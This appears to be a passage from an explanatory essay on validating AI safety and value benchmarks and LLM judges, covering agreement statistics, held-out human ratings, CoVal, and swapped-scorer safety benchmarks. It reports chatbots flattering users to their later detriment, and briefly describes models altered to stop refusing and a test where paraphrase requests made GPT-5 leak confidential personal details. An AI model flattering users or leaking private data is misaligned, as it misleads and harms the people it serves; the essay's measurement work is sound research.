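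The evidence on flattery is a little stronger. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial in which some participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, the team had preregistered the measure as exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

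People nevertheless felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and in a separate study of 500 people, 54.6% chose it over a neutral and a challenging alternative. Ratings collected right after a conversation would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left people less satisfied weeks later. Any harmlessness or respect score based on immediate reactions could have the same problem.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an earlier trial that measured loneliness, emotional dependence and chatbot behaviour, notes that the effects can also vary with people's reasons for using a chatbot. None of these trials tested ImpactBench's own scores. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning people to high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots and measuring their wellbeing some months later.

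### A proxy for a proxy

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when they reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. This is a lenient test for a community-defined value, because a benchmark could pass by citing a regulation that the affected people had no say in. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their exact counts as indicative.

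They describe the typical safety score as a proxy for a proxy. Researchers first replace safety with a set of prompts or scenarios, then replace the model's behaviour in those scenarios with a number, such as the share of requests it refuses. In the invented case, the chatbot's replies to 50 test questions would stand in for the tenants' "respect", and scores from 1 to 7 would stand in for those replies. If none of the 50 questions is about arrears, the topic on which members get lectured, the scores won't reflect the lecturing, even if the judge is perfect.

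Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they examined used isolated, single-turn exchanges and 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. They warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

One remedy the paper proposes is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.9% were for sexual content. The expected failure rate is about 1 in 90,000 requests for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, but its formula gives this one.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected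 failure rates differ about 800-fold. The calculation leaves out severity, though, and one failure on self-harm could be worse than hundreds on sexual content.

### Agreement beyond chance

Whatever the procedure, the developer should check whether it gives the same answer twice. The obvious statistic is the percentage of replies on which two raters agree, but raters can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in *Beyond kappa*, corrects for this. University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen's Kappa)* gives the formula, here in slightly different notation:

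$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is equal to chance.

Suppose two tenants each mark 90 of 100 replies as acceptable, and their verdicts match on 86. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is poor. In ImpactBench, the judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, slightly below the tenants' 86%, but kappa was 0.667. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of only 50%, so the judge's agreement exceeded chance by much more than the tenants' did.

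The 83.3% match rate rests on little data. The 19 outside experts reviewed 18 of the 809 metrics, and only four of those had more than one reviewer, with nine conversations each. The rate is therefore probably 30 matches out of 36, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 92%. The experts also disagreed with each other. On those four metrics, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 and was lowest for whether the chatbot helped users learn in steps. When experts are that divided, matching the majority may mean agreeing with only three experts out of five.

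Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also had the judge score 240 conversations three times. All three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases. Kappa, in a version for more than two ratings, was 0.731.

Plain kappa is less suitable for the tenants' scale because it counts a 6 against a 7 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 7. For ratings like these, researchers usually prefer the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies.

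### How many tenants to ask

One person's rating is often unreliable, but an average of several can be quite good. Think of each rating as a true value plus a random error, and let *T* and *E* be how much the true values and the errors vary (their variances). The reliability of a single rating is

$$\rho = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

Averaging *k* ratings of the same reply leaves *T* alone but divides *E* by *k*, because independent errors partly cancel. Substituting *E*/*k* for *E* and rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

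$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one tenant's rating has a reliability of 0.30, the mean of five tenants' ratings has a reliability of 5(0.30) / (1 + 4(0.30)) = 0.68. Ten tenants would give 0.81, and 20 would give 0.90. The second ten add much less reliability than the first, so beyond a certain point the developer learns more by asking tenants to rate different replies.

A reliability of 0.30 is realistic. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot replies were in mental health conversations, and a single clinician's rating had a reliability of 0.31. The clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with an LLM judge's. A judge can correlate better with clinicians than they do with one another without being better at rating replies, because random error lowers correlations and a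 consistent judge's ratings contain little of it.

Reliability limits validity because, on the same assumptions, a score's correlation with what it is meant to measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. That limit is 0.55 for one tenant's score and 0.83 for the mean of five.

The formula assumes that the tenants are all trying to rate the same thing and that their errors are unrelated. If they disagree about what respect requires, the average will settle at a stable middle value that matches nobody's view. The formula will also fail if they discuss the replies before rating them, since they may then all make the same mistake.

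### A steady judge with the wrong standard

A developer can make a judge's scores more repeatable by running it several times and averaging the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the gains diminish after about 20 runs. An even easier method is to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores. A judge can therefore look much more reliable without marking any better.

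Neither method changes the standard that the judge applies. Suppose the tenants' judge scores politeness, and it reads the reply that warmly thanks a member and then tells her to budget better. Five tenants give the reply an average of 2. The judge gives it a 6, then a 7, and after 20 runs the average is 6.3, which is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With the temperature at zero, the judge might give a 6 every time, so its reliability would be 1 and its error would be 4 points.

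The essay judges behaved much like this. Each had its own level of harshness, which hardly changed with temperature. On just one of four sets of essays, the best judge came closer to the human marks than two trained raters came to each other. In the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A consistent bias can sometimes be tolerable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), judges gave highly repeatable safety ratings, and when they differed from the clinicians' consensus they were usually stricter. Being too strict is the better error for suicide risk, but more runs would not correct it.

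A useless rubric can also produce perfectly consistent verdicts, because a judge that fails every conversation will always agree with itself. ImpactBench includes seven harmful behaviours that involve intruding on a user's planning, and all ten chatbots failed every test of them, 420 conversations in all. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the rubric and the verdicts before they can blame the chatbots.

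Some reliability statistics don't describe the judge. KR-20, a standard coefficient for tests made up of yes/no items, measures how well the items agree with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. A value of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge, because it depends mostly on the replies.

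A better first check is to reword the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and see whether the scores change. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this before comparing a judge with people. It isn't worth asking tenants to rate replies to test a judge that fails this check. Even if the scores hold steady, the judge may still be scoring politeness, and the developer won't find out until members rate some of the same replies.

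## Testing the score against human judgments it has not seen

The tenants' developer has to compare the judge's scores with members' ratings of the same replies to find out whether the judge is scoring respect or only politeness. The comparison needs held-out judgments, which are human ratings or rankings that nobody used to build or tune the score. In the invented case, members discussed the reply that told a woman to budget better, and the developer revised the definition until it ruled that reply out, so a low score for that reply is now very weak evidence that the judge is scoring respect.

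### Designing the test

The members who wrote the definition know best what they meant. But after discussing it for hours, they may rate replies by the agreed wording instead of by how the replies would strike them as readers. Members who missed the meeting are a useful second group. If the judge's scores match the first group's ratings but not the second's, the definition probably doesn't capture what the wider association means by respect. Hired raters are the easiest to recruit, but a match with their ratings would show only that the judge scores replies as outsiders do.

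All raters should say how respectful a reply is overall, without seeing the definition or the judge's score. Raters who go through the definition clause by clause can show whether the judge applies it correctly, but they may not notice what the definition leaves out.

To estimate the chatbot's average score, the developer needs a random sample of real replies. A random sample is less useful for exposing the judge's errors, because if most replies are unobjectionable, a judge that gives everything a 6 will look accurate. The developer could therefore add a second set of replies about arrears and eviction, where members have complained of being lectured, and report the two results separately.

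The number of replies can be fairly small. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a language model can stand in for one human rater. They found that about 100 items with at least three human ratings each are often enough. Training a judge on people's ratings takes more. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the scorers' performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the scorer for a community that supplied fewer was unreliable.

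The number of people who should rate each reply is harder to determine. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. An association with 30 active members can't supply that many, so its developer would have to accept a wider margin of error.

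Leakage occurs when information from the test ratings gets into the score, even indirectly. If a developer tries ten versions of the judge's instructions and reports the one that agrees best with members' ratings, part of that version's lead is probably luck. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version with one set of ratings and reporting its results on another. For the community scorers, researchers used 70% of the original ratings for training and 30% to choose between versions, then tested the chosen version on pictures made from new prompts. Those prompts deliberately covered familiar themes, so the test provides little evidence about subjects outside the communities' libraries.

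### The survey behind CoVal

Hitzig and colleagues' CoVal criteria came from a survey that OpenAI used to compare public opinion with its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Each participant ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 prompts. Most of the replies came from models and were written to reflect different views. All participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

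OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% does not necessarily reflect public approval of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had previously trained on data related to human preferences, so it may have been able to predict which replies people would like without much help from the document. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the replies again without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would be contributing little to the agreement. The tenants' developer could run the same check by deleting the definition from the judge's instructions.

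The survey also provides an example of leakage. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. Because the participants' rankings were used to select the proposals, they can't also serve as independent evidence that the proposals reflect what people want. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants and would have to go back and ask them to find out.

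### How CoVal scores a reply

The team supplied six criteria for each prompt, and with the participants' additions a typical prompt ended up with about 15, from about 17 people. In the full set, a reply's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{met}} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable sum}}$$

Here *r̄ᵢ* is the average rating of criterion *i*, from −10 to 10, and *nᵢ* is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only slightly more weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 points, even though nobody else saw it. Participants' own criteria probably make up more than half of the full set, so individual enthusiasms can have a large effect on the score. The pruned set avoids this problem by giving each criterion equal weight.

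Hitzig and colleagues used both sets to score five models from the GPT-5 family. All five scored above 50%, and an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. This is mildly encouraging, since the score would have been hard to defend if it had favoured that version, but any reasonable safety measure would probably also have ranked it last.

### The follow-up study

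Participants had written their criteria after seeing the original replies, so testing the scores on those replies would have involved leakage. Hitzig and colleagues instead ran a second study with 982 people. Of these, 685 had taken part in the survey and saw only prompts they had worked on before. The other 297, from 31 countries, had seen neither the prompts nor the criteria. The study covered 140 of the 986 prompts, and participants ranked three replies to each:

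- the reply that the crowd had originally ranked highest;
- a version that a language model had rewritten up to three times, each time to satisfy one more criterion;
- a version that the model had rewritten the same number of times to make it clearer and more helpful, without using the criteria.

When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both sets of criteria and for both groups of participants. The result for the new group is more convincing because those people had not written any of the criteria.

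Hitzig and colleagues also averaged everyone's rankings into a single crowd ordering for each prompt. Scores from the full set matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and scores from the pruned set on 76%, or about 2.3 of the three pairs per prompt on average.

### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Because people disagree with one another, the same score can predict individuals' judgments only 60% of the time but match the crowd's judgment 75% of the time, so it can sound poor or decent depending on which figure is reported.

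Suppose that for any two replies, each tenant has a 70% chance of preferring the one that most tenants prefer. Two tenants agree if they both side with the majority (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both go against it (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which happens 58% of the time. A perfect score, one that always favours the majority's choice, still matches an individual tenant only 70% of the time. A panel of seven is more dependable. The chance that at least four of its members side with the true majority is

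$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{7-k} \approx 0.87$$

| Comparison (invented) | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| One tenant and another tenant | 58% |
| One tenant and the majority of seven others | 65% |
| A perfect score and one tenant | 70% |
| A perfect score and the majority of seven | 87% |

The same reasoning reconciles the CoVal results. Suppose that 70% of people side with the majority on every pair, and that the score favours the majority's choice on 75% of pairs. The score then matches 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of individual choices. The 70% is an assumption, but the example shows that the score's better performance on crowds than on individuals needs no separate explanation, because averaging removes much of the disagreement that makes individuals hard to predict.

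A developer can estimate the limit for a particular community from the rate at which two raters agree, *a*:

$$\text{limit} = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With *a* = 0.58, the limit is 0.70. The true limit is somewhat lower if some pairs divide people more than others. Without such a limit, we can't tell whether 60% is bad or close to the best any score could do.

An association choosing one chatbot for everybody can reasonably look at how often the score agrees with the crowd, but a member who wants to know whether she will find the chatbot respectful should look at how often it agrees with individual members. In the invented example, even a score that always matched the crowd would conflict with her choice three times in ten.

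### Weak points in the CoVal test

The scores did worse on the replies from the original survey, matching the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs with the full criteria and 58% with the pruned ones. This is odd, because leakage should have improved those results. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the original replies had a wider range of scores, but a wider range should have improved the results too. They also found that people preferred the higher-scoring reply more reliably when the gap between the two scores was large, and that pairs with small gaps were close to ties.

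The rewriting is a more likely explanation. Two of the three pairs in every follow-up ranking include the reply that the model had edited to satisfy the criteria. The edits raise that reply's score and also add things that participants had asked for. The follow-up is therefore decent evidence that people prefer a reply that contains what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the score can correctly rank the replies that different chatbots actually write. The 58% to 61% range may be the better guide to that, even though it comes from replies that the criteria's authors had seen.

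Those figures also look low beside the 80% agreement that GPT-5 Thinking achieved on the original survey using the Model Spec. OpenAI may have calculated the two kinds of agreement differently, but a capable model using the company's rules seems to have predicted the crowd's judgments better than the crowd's own criteria did.

The figure of just over 60% also leaves out pairs with equal scores. A reply judged on four criteria can get only five different scores, so ties may well be common in the pruned set, and a developer would learn nothing from the score in those cases. Each criterion applies to a single prompt, so the test also couldn't show whether the criteria predict anything about a new question. The tenants' definition is meant to cover questions nobody has asked yet, so their developer would have to include new questions in the test.

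### What the removal of vague criteria may cost

Before scoring anything, Hitzig and colleagues used language-model classifiers to remove criteria that were too subjective to apply, contradictory, unclear or largely irrelevant. Some of this was necessary, since nobody can score a reply against "I like this". But a classifier might also have labelled "doesn't talk down to me" too subjective, even though it is one of the things the tenants care about most.

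Some evidence suggests that people share preferences they can't easily put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. They trained one model on the texts and restricted another to written criteria and features a computer can check. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the restricted model captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In fields such as creative writing and peer review, the share could be as low as 61%. The shortfall tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment, with a correlation of 0.46.

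Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations, including criteria their search had missed, but they don't claim to have proved that unspoken knowledge explains the shortfall. They studied creative and professional work, not chatbot replies. Even so, a value that hundreds of people share may be harder to write down than one person's taste, which would be a particular problem for public input processes.

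The nearly identical results for CoVal's full and pruned sets don't settle the matter, because the team removed the vague criteria from both. The tenants' developer could collect overall ratings and look for replies that meet every clause of the definition but that members still dislike. If members can't explain their dislike, those replies could go into the definition as examples.

### Comparing a judge with people who disagree

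Participants in the OpenAI survey thought that the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture in 47% of their assessments, and that there was a single correct answer in only 29%. Researchers nevertheless usually test an LLM judge against one "correct" rating per item, such as the median of several people's ratings.

Comparing a judge's agreement with a panel to two people's agreement with each other can make the judge look better than people when it isn't. In the invented example, a judge that sides with the majority 70% of the time is exactly as good as one tenant. It agrees with a panel of seven 65% of the time, whereas two tenants agree with each other only 58% of the time. A developer who compares these two figures would wrongly conclude that the judge outperforms the tenants. A fair comparison would also check one tenant's ratings against seven other people, and that tenant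 would score 65% too.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this error in research on judges for software engineering. The study reanalysed three sets of human ratings, covering summaries of code, the messages programmers write to explain a change, and the readability of code. For nearly half of the messages, the six raters differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The study then measured how well each human rater agreed with the rest of the panel. By this standard, the best judges from the original studies did worse than people overall.

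On the most contested items, some judges still seemed to do better than people, but selection can produce this effect too. Items count as contested because their human raters disagreed, so those raters necessarily show low agreement on them, while the judge played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place on the contested code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement. Code summaries have little to do with respect, but the statistical problem is the same for any value on which people differ.

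### Can the judge replace one of the raters?

AltRA-Test avoids the single correct rating by asking what happens to a panel's agreement when a judge takes one person's place. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and pick at least three human ratings for each.
2. Replace one of the human ratings with the judge's and measure agreement in the panel before and after.
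3. Repeat this many times with new samples.
4. Pass the judge if, in at least 95% of the samples, agreement does not fall by more than a set margin.

The default margin allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If the tenants' chance-corrected agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60. With the judge on the panel, disagreement may rise to 0.66, so agreement may fall to 0.34. The test works even if different tenants rate different replies, which suits an association whose members each have ten minutes to spare.

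Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each judge used its best of five prompting techniques. The higher figure may be slightly inflated, since the best of five attempts will sometimes pass by luck. Results depended mainly on the task, so a developer can't assume a judge that passed on one value will pass on another.

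Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little opinion to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, so they propose running the test separately for each group where that matters.

### When one person accepts several ratings

A rater sometimes considers more than one rating reasonable. A tenant may think that explaining what "arrears" means is respectful to a new member and condescending to a long-standing one. If the transcript doesn't show which member asked, she has no good basis for choosing one rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and show that forcing raters to choose can distort the test of an LLM judge.

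Suppose 50 of 100 raters consider the explanation acceptable, 20 consider it unacceptable and 30 think either rating would be fair. The share of "acceptable" ratings will be 80% if those 30 are lenient and 50% if they are strict. A judge could match the raters' views exactly and still look badly wrong if it leaned the other way when it had to choose.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. They prove that this information can't be recovered from forced choices alone unless the form has an option for each combination of ratings. For a yes/no question, adding "could be either" and telling people when to use it is enough. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item without it. That would mean much less work for the tenants, who have little time. The association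 can then decide whether "could be either" counts as a pass.

The validation method can change which judge a developer picks. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen the standard way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. For toxic comments, the standard method ranked the best judge, Mistral Small, second from last.

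However, that case depends on an assumption about how often people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the toxicity dataset contained only forced choices. In an early version of the analysis, with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was best if the assumed rate was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best at 30%. The example shows that the choice of judge can depend on information that forced ratings don't contain, but it doesn't establish which judge was better.

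### Correcting the average with a few hundred ratings

A judge that fails these tests may still be useful if its errors are measurable. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically. The method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. It combines a large number of judge scores with a small number of human ratings:

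$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \; - \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(J_j - H_j\right)$$

*J* is the judge's score for a reply and *H* is the human rating. The first term is the judge's average score over all *N* replies. The second is its average error on the *m* replies that people also rated.

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 of the tenants' replies an average score of 5.9. Members rate a random 300 of these replies and give them an average of 5.1, while the judge's average for the same 300 is 5.8. The judge therefore scores 0.7 too high, and the corrected average for all 10,000 is 5.9 − 0.7 = 5.2. This is slightly higher than the members' 5.1 because the judge's scores suggest that the 300 replies were slightly worse than average.

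*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves, for pass/fail verdicts, that the estimate is right on average whatever the sample sizes. Its margin of error depends on two quantities:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(J-H)}{m}$$

With 10,000 replies, the first part is tiny, and scoring a million more would hardly reduce the margin of error. The second part depends on how closely the judge's scores track the tenants' ratings across replies. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the tenants' ratings have one of 1.5, and the two correlate at 0.6, the corrected average has a 95% margin of about ±0.14, compared with ±0.17 for the 300 ratings alone. That is about as precise as averaging 450 tenant ratings without the judge. If the correlation were only 0.2, the margin would be ±0.19, and the developer would do better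 to ignore the judge and report the tenants' average. The uncorrected average of 5.9 would have a margin of only ±0.02, but it is about 0.7 too high.

Averaging also treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced, which the tenants have not established. The developer can avoid this by correcting the share of acceptable replies instead. If the judge passes 91% of the sample and members pass 78% of it, the judge's pass rate is 13 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 92% of all replies, the corrected share is then 92 − 13 = 79%.

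The correction is valid only for replies like those in the sample. If the members rated only replies that someone had complained about, the judge's error on those replies could be quite different from its error on the rest. A new version of the chatbot also needs new ratings, because the judge may overrate one version's style more than another's. For the same reason, a developer who compares two chatbots should estimate the judge's error separately for each.

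The method also doesn't correct the scores of individual replies. Suppose the judge's scores match members' scores on repairs but are 2 points too high on arrears, which account for 35% of questions. The average error is 0.7 points, so the corrected average is right. But if the developer subtracted 0.7 from every score, good replies about repairs would score 0.7 points too low, and lectures about arrears would still score 1.3 points too high.

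## Testing whether the score tracks this value and not a different one

A judge that scores only politeness can still match the tenants' respect ratings fairly well, because respectful replies are often polite. The developer can find out which quality the judge tracks by asking the tenants to rate politeness too and comparing both sets of ratings with the judge's scores.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

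The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a general version of this comparison, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in 1959. Researchers measure at least two attributes, or traits, by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, five members rated each reply for respect, five others rated it for politeness, and the judge scored it for both.

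| | Judge: respect | Judge: politeness | Tenants: respect | Tenants: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: respect | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge: politeness | 0.74 | (0.85) | | |
| Tenants: respect | **0.55** | 0.40 | (0.68) | |
| Tenants: politeness | 0.62 | **0.66** | 0.45 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. They should be the highest in the table, because a measure should correlate more strongly with itself than with any other measure.

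Each figure in bold compares two methods of measuring the same trait. These figures are the evidence of convergent validity and should be well above zero. A developer who had collected only respect ratings might have been satisfied with the 0.55.

The 0.74 and 0.45 are for different traits measured by the same method. Anything about the method that affects both scores, such as a judge's preference for long replies, raises these figures. The 0.62 and 0.40 are for different traits measured by different methods, so they should be the lowest in the table.

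For discriminant validity, each figure in bold should exceed every figure that compares different traits. The respect score fails this test because it agrees less with the tenants' respect ratings (0.55) than with their politeness ratings (0.62) or the judge's own politeness score (0.74). The judge's politeness score does better, since its agreement with the tenants' politeness ratings (0.66) is lower only than the 0.74 between the judge's two scores.

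Campbell and Fiske also wanted the relationships among traits to be the same whichever method measured them, and checking this takes at least three traits. The tenants' developer could add reply length, or agreement with the member, which an earlier draft of the definition mistakenly rewarded. The methods must also be truly different. A second language model with the same instructions would be almost the same method as the first, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that they measure respect.

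### Correcting for unreliability

The comparison so far is slightly unfair to the respect score. Random error lowers correlations, and the tenants' respect ratings contain more of it than their politeness ratings do. A standard correction estimates what the correlation between two measures would be if neither contained random error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

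Here *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation, and *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The corrected correlation is 0.55 / √(0.80 × 0.68) = 0.75 for respect and 0.62 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.80 for politeness. The judge still tracks politeness better than respect, although the gap has narrowed from 0.07 to 0.05.

The result depends on the reliability estimates. If the reliability of the tenants' respect ratings were 0.59 rather than 0.68, both corrected figures would be 0.80 and the judge would appear to track the two qualities equally well. The judge's reliability matters less here because it affects both figures in the same proportion, so it can't change which is larger. The formula is also valid only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it can produce impossible correlations above 1 when a reliability estimate is too low.

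Sampling error is a bigger problem in practice. With 300 replies, the uncorrected gap of 0.07 has a 95% margin of about ±0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. The developer would need around 500 replies to be reasonably sure the gap is real. A smaller sample could still rule out the worst case, in which the judge tracks politeness closely and respect hardly at all.

### Five benchmarks with their scorers swapped

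Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied the same reasoning to harmlessness. They chose five safety benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions) whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

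All 13 models were open-source. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" versions altered to stop them refusing, and six were models with further training, some for fields such as finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same reply, so differences between scorers can't come from differences in what the models wrote.

The scorers differed widely in what they counted as unsafe. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, flagged about 97% of replies. StrongREJECT's scorer, which looks for specific and convincing help, flagged about 45% of the same replies. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, flagged about 12%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because it barely distinguished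 between them.

Swapping the scorer generally changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. This pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. It is more believable because JailbreakBench's strict scorer gave the most stable results across prompt sets (0.056), and HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had selected for toxic wording, produced the most disagreement between scorers (0.197).

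The choice of benchmark mattered least for models that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest in every combination, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. But one finance model's rank varied across nine of the 13 places. A developer choosing between two fairly good chatbots is usually comparing models in the middle, where the ranking depends most on the scorer.

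### Agreement within and between kinds of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated kinds of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each kind of harm, the convergent figure is the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models on that harm. The discriminant figure is the average correlation, within one benchmark, between that kind of harm and the others.

| Category | Convergent | Discriminant |
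|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The convergent figure is higher in only four of the ten categories, and three of those four margins are below 0.01, too small to be meaningful with 13 models. For the top six categories, it is safest to treat the two figures as equal. Different benchmarks give similar rankings of which models help with fraud, but a model's rank on fraud is also about the same as its rank on malware or adult content. The abliterated models probably contribute to this similarity across categories, because a model that rarely refuses anything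 will score badly in all of them.

The bottom three categories fail much more clearly. A model's privacy ranking in one benchmark is a weak predictor of its privacy ranking in another, and a considerably better predictor of its rankings on other harms in the same benchmark.

Random error is unlikely to explain the observed correlation of 0.290. Under the correction formula, a privacy score that correlates at 0.685 with other scores must have a reliability of at least 0.685², or 0.47. Two equally reliable measures of the same thing should then correlate at 0.47 or more. Quirks that affect all of a benchmark's scores could inflate the 0.685, but then the benchmarks would be measuring those quirks, which is no less of a problem.

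### Why contextual values fare worst

Fraud and adult content are fairly easy to recognise from the text of a reply. Privacy, political campaigning and hate depend more on context, including who is asking, why, and what the reply does with the subject. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, many depended on context in this way. One asked how to use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions. Scorers also disagreed about replies that reflected on the ethics of a harmful scenario, and about refusals that went on to explain the subject.

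Tests of the same idea of privacy can give very different results. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether models could be made to reveal personal details from confidential legal and medical documents. GPT-5 leaked nothing when the request looked like a database query, but it leaked details 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase the document. Two benchmarks meant to measure privacy would therefore give opposite impressions of GPT-5 if one used only database-style queries and the other used only paraphrasing tasks.

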